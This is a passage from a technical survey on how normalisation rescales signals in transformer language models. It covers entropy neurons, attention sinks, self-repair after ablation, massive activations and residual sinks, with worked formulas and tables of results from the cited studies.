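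Weak directions have at least one use other than gating, so their existence alone is not a sign of gating. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studies the weakest 5% of the unembedding's directions in the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. In the 13B model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long vector at the first token, almost entirely within these directions. This vector makes the first token an attention sink, a token that heads can attend to when they have nothing useful to copy. Filtering out the weak directions made the model's predictions much worse and its output often repetitive.

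To find out which tokens depend on these directions, Cancedda swapped the filtered content between different texts instead of deleting it. The swap doesn't change the first token, because it is the same in every text. This time, including the weakest 5% in the swapped content made no clear difference. But filtering only the first token brought the damage back. Cancedda concludes that the weak directions mainly serve the attention sink.

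Entropy neurons can still use some of the same directions. The weakest 5% of directions is about 205 dimensions in Llama 2 7B, and Stolfo and colleagues needed only 40 to identify the neurons. In the 13B model, the last few layers erase the long vector at the first token before the final normalisation. A filter placed after an earlier layer also cannot remove what the last layer writes.

### When the neurons fire

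One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small is neuron 2378 of the last layer. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the loss was slightly lower on tokens the model had predicted correctly and much higher on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. In one text, for example, GPT-2 Small wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron is strongly active at this point and reduces the loss from the error. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B similarly raises the loss on correct predictions and lowers it on confidently wrong ones.

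In repeated text, attention heads called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. If "Mr. Smith" has appeared before, they make "Smith" more likely after the next "Mr." This can make a model very confident, even though another name might follow.

Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small texts of 200 tokens, each made of a 100-token passage repeated once. In the second half, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Entropy neurons changed more than any other neurons in the last layer. When the researchers capped neuron 2378 at its average from the first half, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had evidently been lowering the model's confidence. Capping two other entropy neurons raised the entropy slightly, so those two made the model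 slightly more confident in this setting.

The 70% is relative to an entropy that was already low, and the text is artificial. Each token in the second half is followed by the same token as in the first, so lowering confidence there mostly makes the model's predictions worse. In natural text, a repetition can break off, so lowering confidence is more likely to help. Stolfo and colleagues therefore tried 1,000 web passages that contained a repeated sequence of six tokens. Neuron 2378 again had the largest effect, but capping it reduced the entropy by at most 20%. Another neuron, 2870, was active mainly over the first few tokens of a repetition, when there is the least evidence that the text will continue as before.

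To find what activates neuron 2378, the researchers forced induction heads to attend only to the first token of the text, as heads typically do when idle. Disabling the strongest induction head this way cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Disabling two more as well brought the activation close to its level in the first half. Disabling other heads from the same layers had little effect.

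The neuron seems to respond to a general sign that the text is repeating, not to the particular token that the head copies. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced the strongest head's output with its average over repeated text, which removes information about individual tokens, the neuron's activation fell only to about 8. But the same average barely activated the neuron when they inserted it in the first half, where nothing was repeating, so other components must also contribute.

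The path from the induction heads to the entropy neurons is also indirect. For five of the six neurons, the change in activation came mostly from later components, especially one attention head in the last layer and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10. The heads' direct contribution often had the opposite sign to their overall effect. Stolfo and colleagues did not trace the steps in between.

Models can also lower their confidence without changing the scale. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. When Pythia 410M is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble the overall token frequencies in its training text, and one neuron in the last layer moves them closer to those frequencies. It does this by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model tends to overestimate their probability. In Pythia 1B, ablating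 such neurons changed the distance between predictions and token frequencies about as much as ablating entropy neurons did, whereas in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a much larger effect. The Pythia models may depend less on the normalisation scale because they have this alternative.

### Raising confidence as the stream gets shorter

The same mechanism can also make a model more confident. In the small transformers that Mohammadpour and Franke trained to infer a hidden cause from its effects, the final scale shrinks when a second effect agrees with the first. If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, the model should be 80% confident after one effect and 94% confident after two that agree, which doubles the log-odds from 1.39 to 2.77.

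Mohammadpour and Franke split this gain into two factors. Let $N$ be the evidence that the stream holds along the readout and $\sigma$ the final scale, so that the log-odds are $N/\sigma$ once the constant from the learned bias is subtracted. With $\langle\cdot\rangle_1$ for the average over cases with one effect and $\langle\cdot\rangle_2$ for the average over cases with two agreeing effects, the gain is

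$$\frac{\langle N/\sigma\rangle_2}{\langle N/\sigma\rangle_1}=\frac{\langle N\rangle_2}{\langle N\rangle_1}\times S.$$

The first factor on the right, the write factor, measures how much more evidence the components have written. The scale factor $S$ accounts for the rest of the gain, which is most of it.

Their measurements of attention show why the write factor is small. After two effects, each token contributes 0.54 to 0.57 times what it does alone. Two agreeing effects therefore put only 1.08 to 1.14 times as much evidence into the stream as one does. If later layers added nothing, the scale would have to multiply that evidence by about 1.8 to reach the correct doubling.

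A simplified calculation shows that it can. Suppose the stream consists of an evidence part of length $e$ and, at right angles to it, a part of length $v$ that identifies which variable the token stands for. Averaging two agreeing effects leaves the evidence part as it was but halves the identifying part, through the cancellation described earlier. The reading then increases by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{e^2+v^2}{e^2+v^2/4}}.$$

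This is 1.75 when the identifying part is three times as long as the evidence part, and it approaches 2 as the identifying part gets longer. In the trained embeddings, the identifying part is much larger and accounts for most of the shrinkage. The models therefore get close to Bayes' rule without any neuron dedicated to counting the evidence.

The models fall short of the full doubling on combinations held out of training, where the stream shrinks less. To find the reason, Mohammadpour and Franke expanded $\sigma^2$ into contributions from the embeddings, the two attention layers and the two MLP layers:

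$$\sigma^2=\sum_m \operatorname{var}(m)+2\sum_{m<m'}\operatorname{cov}(m,m'),$$

leaving out the tiny constant in the denominator. The variances, which depend on the length of each write, changed about as much as usual. The shortfall came from the covariances, which depend on the angles between writes, and was spread over several pairs of components. A scale that depends on such cancellation is therefore sensitive to small misalignments. A single neuron writing a long vector into an unused direction avoids this problem, though it can only make the stream longer unless there is something to cancel.

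### Tests in newer models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, asked whether entropy neurons restrain copying when a text contradicts what the model has learned. They gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", followed by the start of the same sentence. A model could complete it from the text ("Italy"), from memory ("France") or with something else. They then replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average. They had identified these neurons from the weights alone, selecting those with a high null-space fraction and a nearly uniform effect across the vocabulary.

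In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 such neurons, fewer than 0.2% of those in the last layer, caused 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither source to switch to the text, compared with 0.3% for random sets of the same size. Only 0.4% of answers from memory switched to the text, compared with 0.2% for random sets. Tighidet and colleagues report larger shifts towards the text for Llama-3-8B (6.2%) and GPT-2 (3.3%) and a smaller one for Pythia-1.4B (2%). In Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, ablating the entropy neurons changed more answers in total than ablating about 99% of the random sets did. The figures for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B were 91% and 92.5%, which could easily be chance.

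The direction of the shift agrees with the induction results, but the normalisation scale cannot explain it in Llama-3-8B. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's highest-ranked token as its answer, and Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, which has no bias, so a change of scale cannot alter the ranking. The switched answers must come from the small part of the neurons' output that reaches the logits, which can change which answer ranks first when two are nearly tied.

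It is also unclear whether the neurons chosen in Llama-3-8B change the scale much. Their output weight vectors have smaller norms than those of other neurons in the layer, whereas in GPT-2 they have larger ones, so they would need very large activations to increase the residual stream's norm noticeably. Tighidet and colleagues did not report a frozen-scale test, which could settle this.

Training a model to follow instructions often changes how confident it is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested whether entropy neurons could be responsible by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The two versions shared eight entropy neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and nine each in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. For the shared neurons, a measure that combines the length of the weights with their effect on the logits differed by no more than about 2% on average, so changes to the neurons'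 output weights can hardly explain a difference in confidence. But the comparison covered only weights, and earlier layers could still make the same neurons fire more or less often after instruction tuning.

The largest models in these studies of entropy neurons have about 8 billion parameters. There appear to be no tests in newer families such as Qwen3 or Gemma 3, or in the much larger models now in use. The mechanism does occur in Llama 2 7B, which has RMSNorm and gated MLPs, so neither feature rules it out.

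## Why can removing a component strengthen the signals that remain?

Entropy neurons weaken all the logits by increasing the norm of the final residual stream. Ablating a component usually reduces that norm, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and the other components' outputs affect the logits more strongly. This can make the ablated component look less important than it was, because the stronger remaining signals partly make up for its missing contribution.

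### Measuring self-repair

Earlier studies had found that later components sometimes make up for an ablated one, but they had looked only at narrow tasks or removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. They mostly used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text. A head's direct effect (DE), in their usage, is the contribution to the correct next token's logit that direct logit attribution assigns to it, using the intact run's scale. They define

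$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and replacing its output removes that contribution but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The logits are first shifted to average zero, so a change shared by every token in the vocabulary doesn't count as repair.

Across a million tokens, ablating many of the heads in Pythia-1B reduced the model's performance by less than the heads' direct effect. Some of these heads were in the last layer, which is surprising because Pythia models run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel on the same input. No later attention or MLP component receives the output of the last layer's heads, so only the final normalisation can compensate for their removal.

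### The formula

Let $x$ be the final stream, $r$ the folded unembedding row for the correct token, and $\delta$ the head's new write minus its old one. $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation scales before and after ablation. Leaving out any constant from a bias, the logit is $r\cdot x/S$ before ablation, and afterwards it is

$$\text{logit}'=\frac{r\cdot(x+\delta)}{S'}=\frac{S}{S'}\left(\frac{r\cdot x}{S}+\frac{r\cdot\delta}{S}\right)=\frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit}+\Delta\mathrm{DE}).$$

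Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

The first term comes from rescaling the existing logit, and the second is the lost contribution, measured on the new scale. Subtracting $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ leaves a self-repair of $(S/S'-1)(\text{logit}+\Delta\mathrm{DE})$. For a given change of scale, self-repair is proportional to the remaining logit, most of which comes from other components.

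The table applies this to a logit of 15 and a head whose direct effect of 0.5 disappears.

| S/S′ | New logit | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 14.21 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 1.00 | 14.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | 14.79 | −0.21 | 0.29 |
| 1.04 | 15.08 | +0.08 | 0.58 |

At a ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, so 0.29 appears to have been repaired even though no later component has reacted. At a ratio of 1.04, removing a head that supported the correct token raises that token's logit.

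Repairing a logit in this sense does not restore the correct prediction, because the smaller divisor scales all the logits equally and only makes the model more confident in the token it already ranks first. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15.0 before the ablation and a rival has 14.8. Losing 0.5 puts the correct token 0.3 behind. Multiplying both logits by 1.02 then gives 14.79 for the correct token and 15.10 for the rival, so the rival's lead grows slightly.

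### Why the stream usually gets shorter

Write the stream as $u+c$, where $c$ is the head's write and $u$ is everything else. Replacing $c$ with $c'$ changes the squared length by

$$\lVert u+c'\rVert^2-\lVert u+c\rVert^2=2\,u\cdot(c'-c)+\lVert c'\rVert^2-\lVert c\rVert^2.$$

In zero ablation, $c'$ is zero, so the stream gets shorter unless the head's output opposed the rest of the stream strongly enough to shorten it. In resample ablation, $c'$ is typically about as long as $c$, so the change in the stream's length depends mainly on how closely each aligns with $u$. Mean ablation falls between the two because the average of many different vectors is shorter than a typical one of them.

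Rushing and Nanda suggest that components often write in partly the same direction. When a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components are probably promoting it too. An output taken from unrelated text lacks this alignment. For example, suppose a head's write is a tenth as long as the rest of the stream and has a cosine of 0.3 with it. Deleting the write gives a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.034, and replacing it with an equally long write at right angles to the rest gives 1.029. If the original write had also been at right angles to the rest, the ratios would have been only 1.005 and 1.

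They checked the direction of the change for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well. They ran the model on a million tokens and kept the 2% where the head's direct effect was highest.

| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Tokens at which the scale fell |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Its output on unrelated text | 90.66% |
| Mean | Its average output | 98.75% |
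| Zero | Nothing | 100% |

These percentages include even tiny falls. For another head in that layer, zero ablation shortened the stream by about 5%, which would strengthen the remaining logits by about 5%. Zero-ablating a last-layer head also sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it, as in the last row of the worked example. In GPT-2 Small, zero ablation changed the scale far more than the other two types of ablation for one last-layer head, but all three had similar effects for another.

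### How much of self-repair comes from the scale?

Rushing and Nanda estimate that changes in the final normalisation scale restore "possibly 30%" of a head's direct effect. They added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the scale. At each of a head's top 2% of tokens, they divided this remainder by the head's original direct effect and limited the result to between 0 and 100%. The average was around 30% in many layers of most of the models they tested.

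The paper calculates this as a share of the head's direct effect, although its introduction describes it as a share of self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the total repair is 0.6, including 0.3 from the scale, the scale's contribution equals 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

The cap keeps tokens with extreme ratios from dominating the average, but it also makes the average hard to interpret. Rushing and Nanda point out that the figure could partly mean that the scale effect exceeds the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases. The cap also turns negative values into zero, so noise alone can push the average up. If the true share were −50% at half the tokens and +50% at the other half, the capped average would be 25% instead of zero. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. The figure also covers only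 the final normalisation. When an ablation changes the scale at an earlier layer, the outputs of later heads and MLPs change as a result.

Much of the rest comes from an effect called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that write, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was strongest.

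Attention can also compensate for a removed input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* describes a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens that carry the same information. If a researcher blocks one token, the softmax shifts its weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same.

### Later evidence on the estimate

No later study appears to repeat the 30% calculation. The closest measurement is the 49% average error in direct logit attribution that Baroni and colleagues found, described earlier. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 49% is relative to the actual change in the logit rather than the head's attributed contribution, and it includes changes shared by all the logits, which Rushing and Nanda removed.

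When compensation is nearly complete, most of it seems to come from later components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* examines GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three heads contribute about 2.5 to the difference between the two names' logits, yet zero ablation of all three lowers the difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the remaining heads' contribution goes from −0.77 to +0.39. A smaller normalisation divisor cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one, and it could triple the backup heads' contribution only if the stream shrank to a third of its length.

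Freezing every divisor left the backups with most of their extra importance, but it lowered the average change in importance for the other heads from about zero to slightly negative. The changing scale had evidently been making unrelated heads look more important after the ablation. Freezing it made the backups easier to pick out, and the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

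Ahmad and colleagues found a much smaller figure than 30%, but for a different intervention. They studied true-or-false questions in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they moved the activations of the one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict to the values for the opposite answer, or well past them. They then tracked one compensating neuron per model. If a neuron contributes $E$ before the intervention, a change of scale alone can alter its contribution by $(S/S'-1)E$. That amount was at most 4.5% of the change they observed, and in half the cases it had the wrong sign. On true statements, the Gemma neuron went from lowering the correct answer's margin by 1.42 to raising it by 1.22.

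This does not overturn the earlier estimate, because moving an activation to the opposite value adds an opposing signal rather than deleting one. On true statements, the largest doses made the final residual stream vector longer in Gemma and Qwen. Ahmad and colleagues accept that deleting a component has a real scale effect, and they keep the frozen-scale test for that case.

Their other results support the idea behind anti-erasure. Of the 81 neurons and other weight directions they tested across four models, 68 changed their contribution roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. A component that switched on only after damage would show a threshold. The opposition therefore seems to be present in the intact model and to weaken when the signal is ablated.

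### Is this gating in the full sense?

The scale effect fits the definition of gating by normalisation, because changing the divisor changes the remaining readouts. But there is no evidence that models learned it as a way to gate signals. It follows from the division and from the tendency of components to agree, so it should appear in any model that normalises its final stream. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but later saw this part of it as a side effect. Ablation can produce internal states that no input would produce, and training does not reward a model for handling them.

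The case that entropy neurons act through normalisation is stronger because their large-norm weights would otherwise serve little purpose. An attention head that promotes the right token is already useful for its direct contribution, so no effect on normalisation is needed to explain its role.

The same arithmetic applies in the intact model. Each component whose output aligns with the rest of the stream lengthens it, which slightly reduces every other component's contribution. The weights were trained with this reduction present, and a model might rely on it, for instance to keep its predictions from becoming overconfident when many components align. Ablating a head cannot show whether the model relies on it. A better test would be to leave the head in place on ordinary text, compute the divisor without the head's output, and see whether the predictions get worse.

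### What this means for ablation studies

Ablating a component removes its contribution to a logit and also rescales everything else. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's length most, or freezing the normalisation. They expect the problem to matter less for studies that only need to identify the important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Borderline components are more likely to be misjudged. For example, if the logit is 15 and the scale falls by 2%, removing any head with a direct effect below 0.3 raises the logit, so the head appears harmful.

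Freezing the scale is suitable for measuring what a head contributed to the intact model's output. A researcher who plans to delete the head permanently should let the scale change, because the smaller divisor is part of the deletion's effect.

Gradient-based methods can freeze the scale too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* tests the constant-scale gradients described earlier by dropping them from its full method and measuring how much a model's prediction worsens when the input tokens ranked as important are removed. For Llama-3.2-1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.36, meaning the method had become much worse at finding the tokens that mattered. Scores also fell in most other combinations of model and dataset, but in Qwen2.5-3B they rose on five of the six datasets, so freezing the scale does not always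 give a better ranking.

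## Do very large activations rescale the rest of the residual stream?

In many transformers, a few values in the residual stream are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These values necessarily increase the normalisation scale, which weakens every other signal at the same token. It is harder to establish whether training produces them because of this effect, since most ways of removing a very large value also remove something else. Experiments from 2026 make this explanation plausible, but few of them isolate the effect of the scale.

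### Massive activations, residual sinks and attention sinks

Massive activations and residual sinks both involve unusually large values in a language model's residual stream. Massive activations usually occur at only a few tokens, often the first, while a residual sink is a fixed dimension that is large at nearly all tokens. An attention sink is a token whose value vector has a small norm, so it adds little to a head's output even when it gets most of the attention.

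These outliers often occur together, but not always. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, by Qiu, Huang and colleagues, compares four open models.

| Model | Attention sink | Massive activations | Residual sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | First token | Above 1,000 in dimensions 1423 and 1806 | Dimension 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Weak | None (largest value 38.5) | Dimension 1572 |
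| GPT-OSS | None on real tokens | None | Yes |

Qwen3-Next has learned gates on its attention outputs, and GPT-OSS has a learned substitute for the sink token. Either addition seems to make massive activations unnecessary, but residual sinks remain. The same happened when Qiu and colleagues trained a model with linear attention, which has no softmax. Softmax attention therefore seems to explain massive activations but not residual sinks.

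Normalisation connects massive activations to attention sinks by shrinking the other signals in the residual stream. If one entry is 1,000 and the rest of the vector has length 50, normalisation leaves the other signals at about 5% of the strength they would have without that entry. The normalised vector is then almost the same whatever the text, so a head's key matrix turns it into a nearly constant key, and the head can learn queries that match it.

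### The rescaling hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues propose that outliers matter mainly because they enlarge the divisor in softmax and RMSNorm, which shrinks everything else. They call this outlier-driven rescaling. In softmax, the attention weights must sum to 1. If a sink token receives 90% of the weight and has a value vector near zero, the other tokens' combined contribution falls to a tenth of what it would be without the sink. In RMSNorm, a residual sink, which is a dimension with very large activations, accounts for most of the residual vector's norm, so dividing by the root mean square makes the other dimensions smaller than they would be without it.

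As described earlier, a small learned gain can keep most of the large value itself from reaching the next layer. Suppose one dimension makes up a fraction $q$ of the stream's length, and its gain is at most $\epsilon$ times the largest gain, $\gamma_{\max}$. Then

$$\mathrm{RMS}\bigl(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\bigr)\le\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-q^2)+\epsilon^2q^2}.$$

When the gain at the outlier dimension is tiny, the output gets shorter as the outlier grows. For $q=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.006$, the square root is 0.44, and nearly all of that comes from the other dimensions.

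In a 24.6-billion-parameter model with gated attention, dimension 304 was a residual sink. Most gains were close to 1, but the gain at that dimension was far lower in every layer, with a minimum of 0.004 (the paper's introduction gives 0.006 as an example). The stream has 2,048 dimensions, so no entry can exceed $\sqrt{2048}\approx45$ after division. A gain of 0.004 reduces even an entry of 45 to 0.18, which is less than a typical entry.

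The tiny gains show that the outlier adds little to what the next layer reads, unless unusually large weights compensate, but they don't explain why the outlier exists. Training would still favour small gains for that dimension in later layers if some other part of training had produced the huge value.

A residual sink can work as a gate only if its size varies relative to the rest of the stream. If it made up the same fraction of the stream at every token, the model could get the same effect by making all its other gains smaller. A sink of constant absolute size could instead preserve information about the length of the other signals, as mentioned earlier for components of constant length. Suppose the other signals have length 1 at one token and 2 at another. Without a sink, normalisation makes them equally long. With a constant entry of 10 alongside them, normalisation divides by nearly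 the same number at both tokens, so the second token's signals stay almost twice as long as the first's. Qiu and colleagues describe residual sinks as independent of the input, which would suit this use, but they did not investigate why training needs the rescaling.

### Training without a shared divisor

If outliers exist to enlarge a divisor, they should disappear when no divisor is shared between dimensions. Qiu and colleagues tested this in models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens. They replaced RMSNorm with a function called Dynamic Tanh,

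$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta,$$

which squashes each entry separately, with a learned number $\alpha$ setting how strongly. A large value in one dimension then has no effect on the others. The table also includes models with gated attention, where learned gates can reduce an attention layer's output directly.

| Normalisation | Attention | Peak learning rate | Largest activation | Final loss |
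|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Ordinary | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Tanh | Ordinary | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| RMSNorm | Gated | 0.0043 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Tanh | Gated | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |

With ordinary attention, replacing RMSNorm with tanh cut the largest activation from about 6,000 to 73 and raised the loss by 0.252. (The paper reports 0.259, but that figure compares the tanh model with an RMSNorm model that uses gated attention.) Qiu and colleagues conclude that outlier-driven rescaling is essential for stable training and good performance.

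The rise in loss is weak evidence for that conclusion. The tanh model converged only at the lowest of the four learning rates tried, about a ninth of the RMSNorm model's. A model that takes much smaller steps over the same number of tokens may well end with a higher loss, whatever its normalisation. The comparison does not include an RMSNorm model trained at the same low rate, which would show how much of the gap the learning rate explains. The need for a low rate could result from losing the rescaling or from another difference between the two functions. Unlike RMSNorm, tanh does not cancel changes in the stream's length, and as the stream grows, more entries saturate near 1 or −1, where gradients almost vanish.

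The fall in the largest activation is more convincing. The learning rate affects outliers, which shrank in the 24.6-billion-parameter model as the rate fell towards the end of training. But with gated attention, the tanh model had a largest activation nearly 90 times smaller than the RMSNorm model's, while its learning rate was only about half as large. So the outliers also depend on the normalisation. Two explanations remain, because RMSNorm both makes large values useful for rescaling and penalises them little, whereas tanh penalises them by saturating.

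Adding gates to attention reduced the degradation caused by tanh from 0.252 to 0.084, so attention seems to be involved in much of it. Part of the improvement may come from the higher learning rate that the gates made possible.

Another result from the same study separates these explanations better. In the comparison of learned gates described earlier, a single gate value after each RMSNorm reduced residual sinks about as much as separate values for every dimension. RMSNorm still let these models use large values with little penalty, yet fewer appeared once the gate provided another way to set the overall strength of the output. The rescaling hypothesis predicts this, although adding a gate also changes the course of training.

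### Clipping the largest values

Qiu and colleagues also kept RMSNorm and capped every value in the stream during training. The table shows the final loss, with the increase over the uncapped model in brackets.

| Cap | Ordinary attention | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| 1,000 | 1.970 (+0.006) | 1.958 (+0.001) |
| 100 | Diverged | Not reported |
| 10 | Diverged | 1.960 (+0.003) |

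With ordinary attention, a cap of 1,000 caused frequent spikes in the loss, and a cap of 100 made training diverge. With gated attention, training did not diverge even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. The divergence must therefore depend largely on attention, as Qiu and colleagues also conclude, and does not show that the model needs a very large normalisation scale. They attribute the remaining increase in loss to residual sinks, but it is so small that only repeated runs could distinguish it from chance.

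Besides reducing the scale of the residual stream, a cap on activations changes the stream's direction and blocks the gradient through every value that reaches the cap. It also weakens the constant key that makes the first token an attention sink. Any of these other effects could disturb training even if the normalisation scale stayed the same.

Capping individual values also doesn't prevent rescaling. A residual stream vector with 2,048 entries can have a norm of 452 with no entry above 10. A model could still rescale the stream by spreading a large write over many dimensions, or by shrinking everything else so that a smaller write is enough. The small loss under a cap of 10 therefore shows that a model with gated attention hardly needs huge individual values, but not whether it needs to control its normalisation scale.

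A gentler restriction gave similar results. In the usual gated MLP, the gate function has no upper limit, so a neuron's output can grow very large. Replacing it with a sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1, reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. Qiu and colleagues attribute this increase, too, to restricting outliers. With gated attention, however, the sigmoid version had a slightly lower loss than the usual one (1.955 against 1.957), even without any gate on the normalisation, so the problem evidently lay in attention here too.

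### Do massive activations return when training has an alternative?

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests whether massive activations arise because one stream serves too many purposes. Its models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, had a separate protected channel from which they produced their predictions. At matched loss, the usual massive activation still formed inside that channel, in a fixed dimension at the start token. Pressure to keep the channel sparse made the activation larger. The paper takes this as evidence that massive activations have a function.

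The result suggests that training reliably favours very large activations wherever the model reads out its answer. It is weaker evidence of what they do there, because they would return just as reliably if they were a by-product of training with normalisation or served only as a constant key for attention.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) studies the layer in which massive activations first become extreme. Removing that layer's MLP made them fade in deeper layers. Removing the RMSNorm before the MLP instead left them visible throughout the network, though normalisation strongly influenced their size. Outliers nearly vanished without RMSNorm in the tanh experiment, but that experiment seems to address a different stage. Weights that have already learned to produce a huge value can still do so after one normalisation step is removed, while a model trained without any shared divisor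 may never learn to.

### Varying one dimension in video models

Editing a trained model avoids the training differences that complicate the tanh and clipping results. In the video experiment described earlier, Cheng and colleagues found that zeroing a token's dominant dimension strengthened its next writes, while enlarging that dimension weakened them. The graded response in both directions is good evidence that this dimension can rescale what a token writes. A little of the effect also spread through attention to unaltered interior tokens, whose attention writes rose to 1.07 times normal when the dimension was zeroed and fell to 0.89 times normal when it was enlarged.

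Cheng and colleagues also argue that the models use this ability, placing the largest values where the video contains the least information. An encoder first compresses the video into a series of frames, padding the start and the borders. In one model, Wan2.1, erasing spatial detail from the first compressed frame damaged the decoded video about a quarter as much as erasing it from a later frame. The dominant dimension was largest in the first frame and also raised along frame borders. When the researchers gave central rows the position codes of border rows, the peaks moved to the centre, so the model had learned to place them by position.

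However, the natural differences are much smaller than the experimental ones. In the interior of the first frame, the dominant value was about 19% larger than in a typical later frame. At frame borders, it was at most 10% larger than in the interior. If this dimension holds half of a token's squared length, as the change in writes suggested, a 19% increase would weaken the other readings by about 9%, and a 10% increase would weaken them by about 5%. The models may well damp some tokens more than others, but the effect in ordinary use is probably modest.

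Strengthening the pattern improved the videos slightly. In one test on Wan2.1, raising the dominant dimension at the first frame and the borders increased a standard quality score from 82.01 to 82.24. Raising either of two ordinary dimensions instead gave 81.97 and 81.99. Those dimensions have much smaller values, and the method scales each one to its own maximum, so the control changes don't match the main change in length. The measurement of writes has no length-matched control either.

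### A bias and a gain in linear attention

*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sink can do two jobs at once in linear attention. A linear-attention head keeps its memory of earlier tokens in a fixed-size matrix instead of storing every token. To use the memory, it multiplies the matrix by a query and, in the designs the proof covers, normalises the result with its own RMSNorm. In the models Ma and colleagues studied, most of the matrices' squared length, summed over all heads, lies along one fixed direction per head, close to the average of the values the head stores. They call this part the state sink.

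Write the result of a query as $b+u$, where $b$ comes from the sink and $u$ is the rest, at right angles to it. With $d_v$ entries, and leaving out the gain and the tiny constant,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(b+u)=\sqrt{d_v}\,\frac{b+u}{\sqrt{\lVert b\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2}}\approx\sqrt{d_v}\left(\frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert}+\frac{u}{\lVert b\rVert}\right)$$

when $b$ is much longer than $u$. The first term in the bracket is a bias, since it has length 1 and a fixed direction (apart from its sign). The second is the remaining content, divided by the length of the sink's part. Doubling $b$ leaves the bias alone and halves the content. The error of the approximation, relative to the length of the output, is at most $\lVert u\rVert^2/(2\lVert b\rVert^2)$.

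In the median head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, $b$ was about 2.3 times as long as $u$. At that ratio, the approximation is off by about 9%. The sink reduces the content to 40% of the strength it would otherwise have, so the rescaling is substantial in ordinary use.

Whether it acts as a gate that responds to the text is less clear. Ma and colleagues altered the memories once, at the end of 3,584-token prompts, and measured the loss on the next 512 tokens. Removing the sinks raised the loss by 0.073 per token. Replacing each sink with its average over other prompts raised it by only 0.002, so the prompt-specific information in the sinks hardly affects the loss. But the length of $b$ also depends on the current query, and the replacement preserves that dependence, so a sink that is the same for every prompt could still damp the memory more at some tokens than at others.

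Removing the sink removes both the bias and the gain, so we can't tell from the loss of 0.073 which one the later layers rely on. The lemma also covers only the output of individual heads, before it reaches the residual stream. But it shows that normalisation can make a sink act as both a bias and a gain, so it is worth testing for both when a sink appears in the stream.

### When the direction matters more than the size

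Tuomi separated direction from scale for another large component, the average of the residual stream over ordinary text. This is the shared direction that keeps most of Phi-2's MLP neurons inactive. It makes up 33% to 44% of the stream's length across the model's layers.

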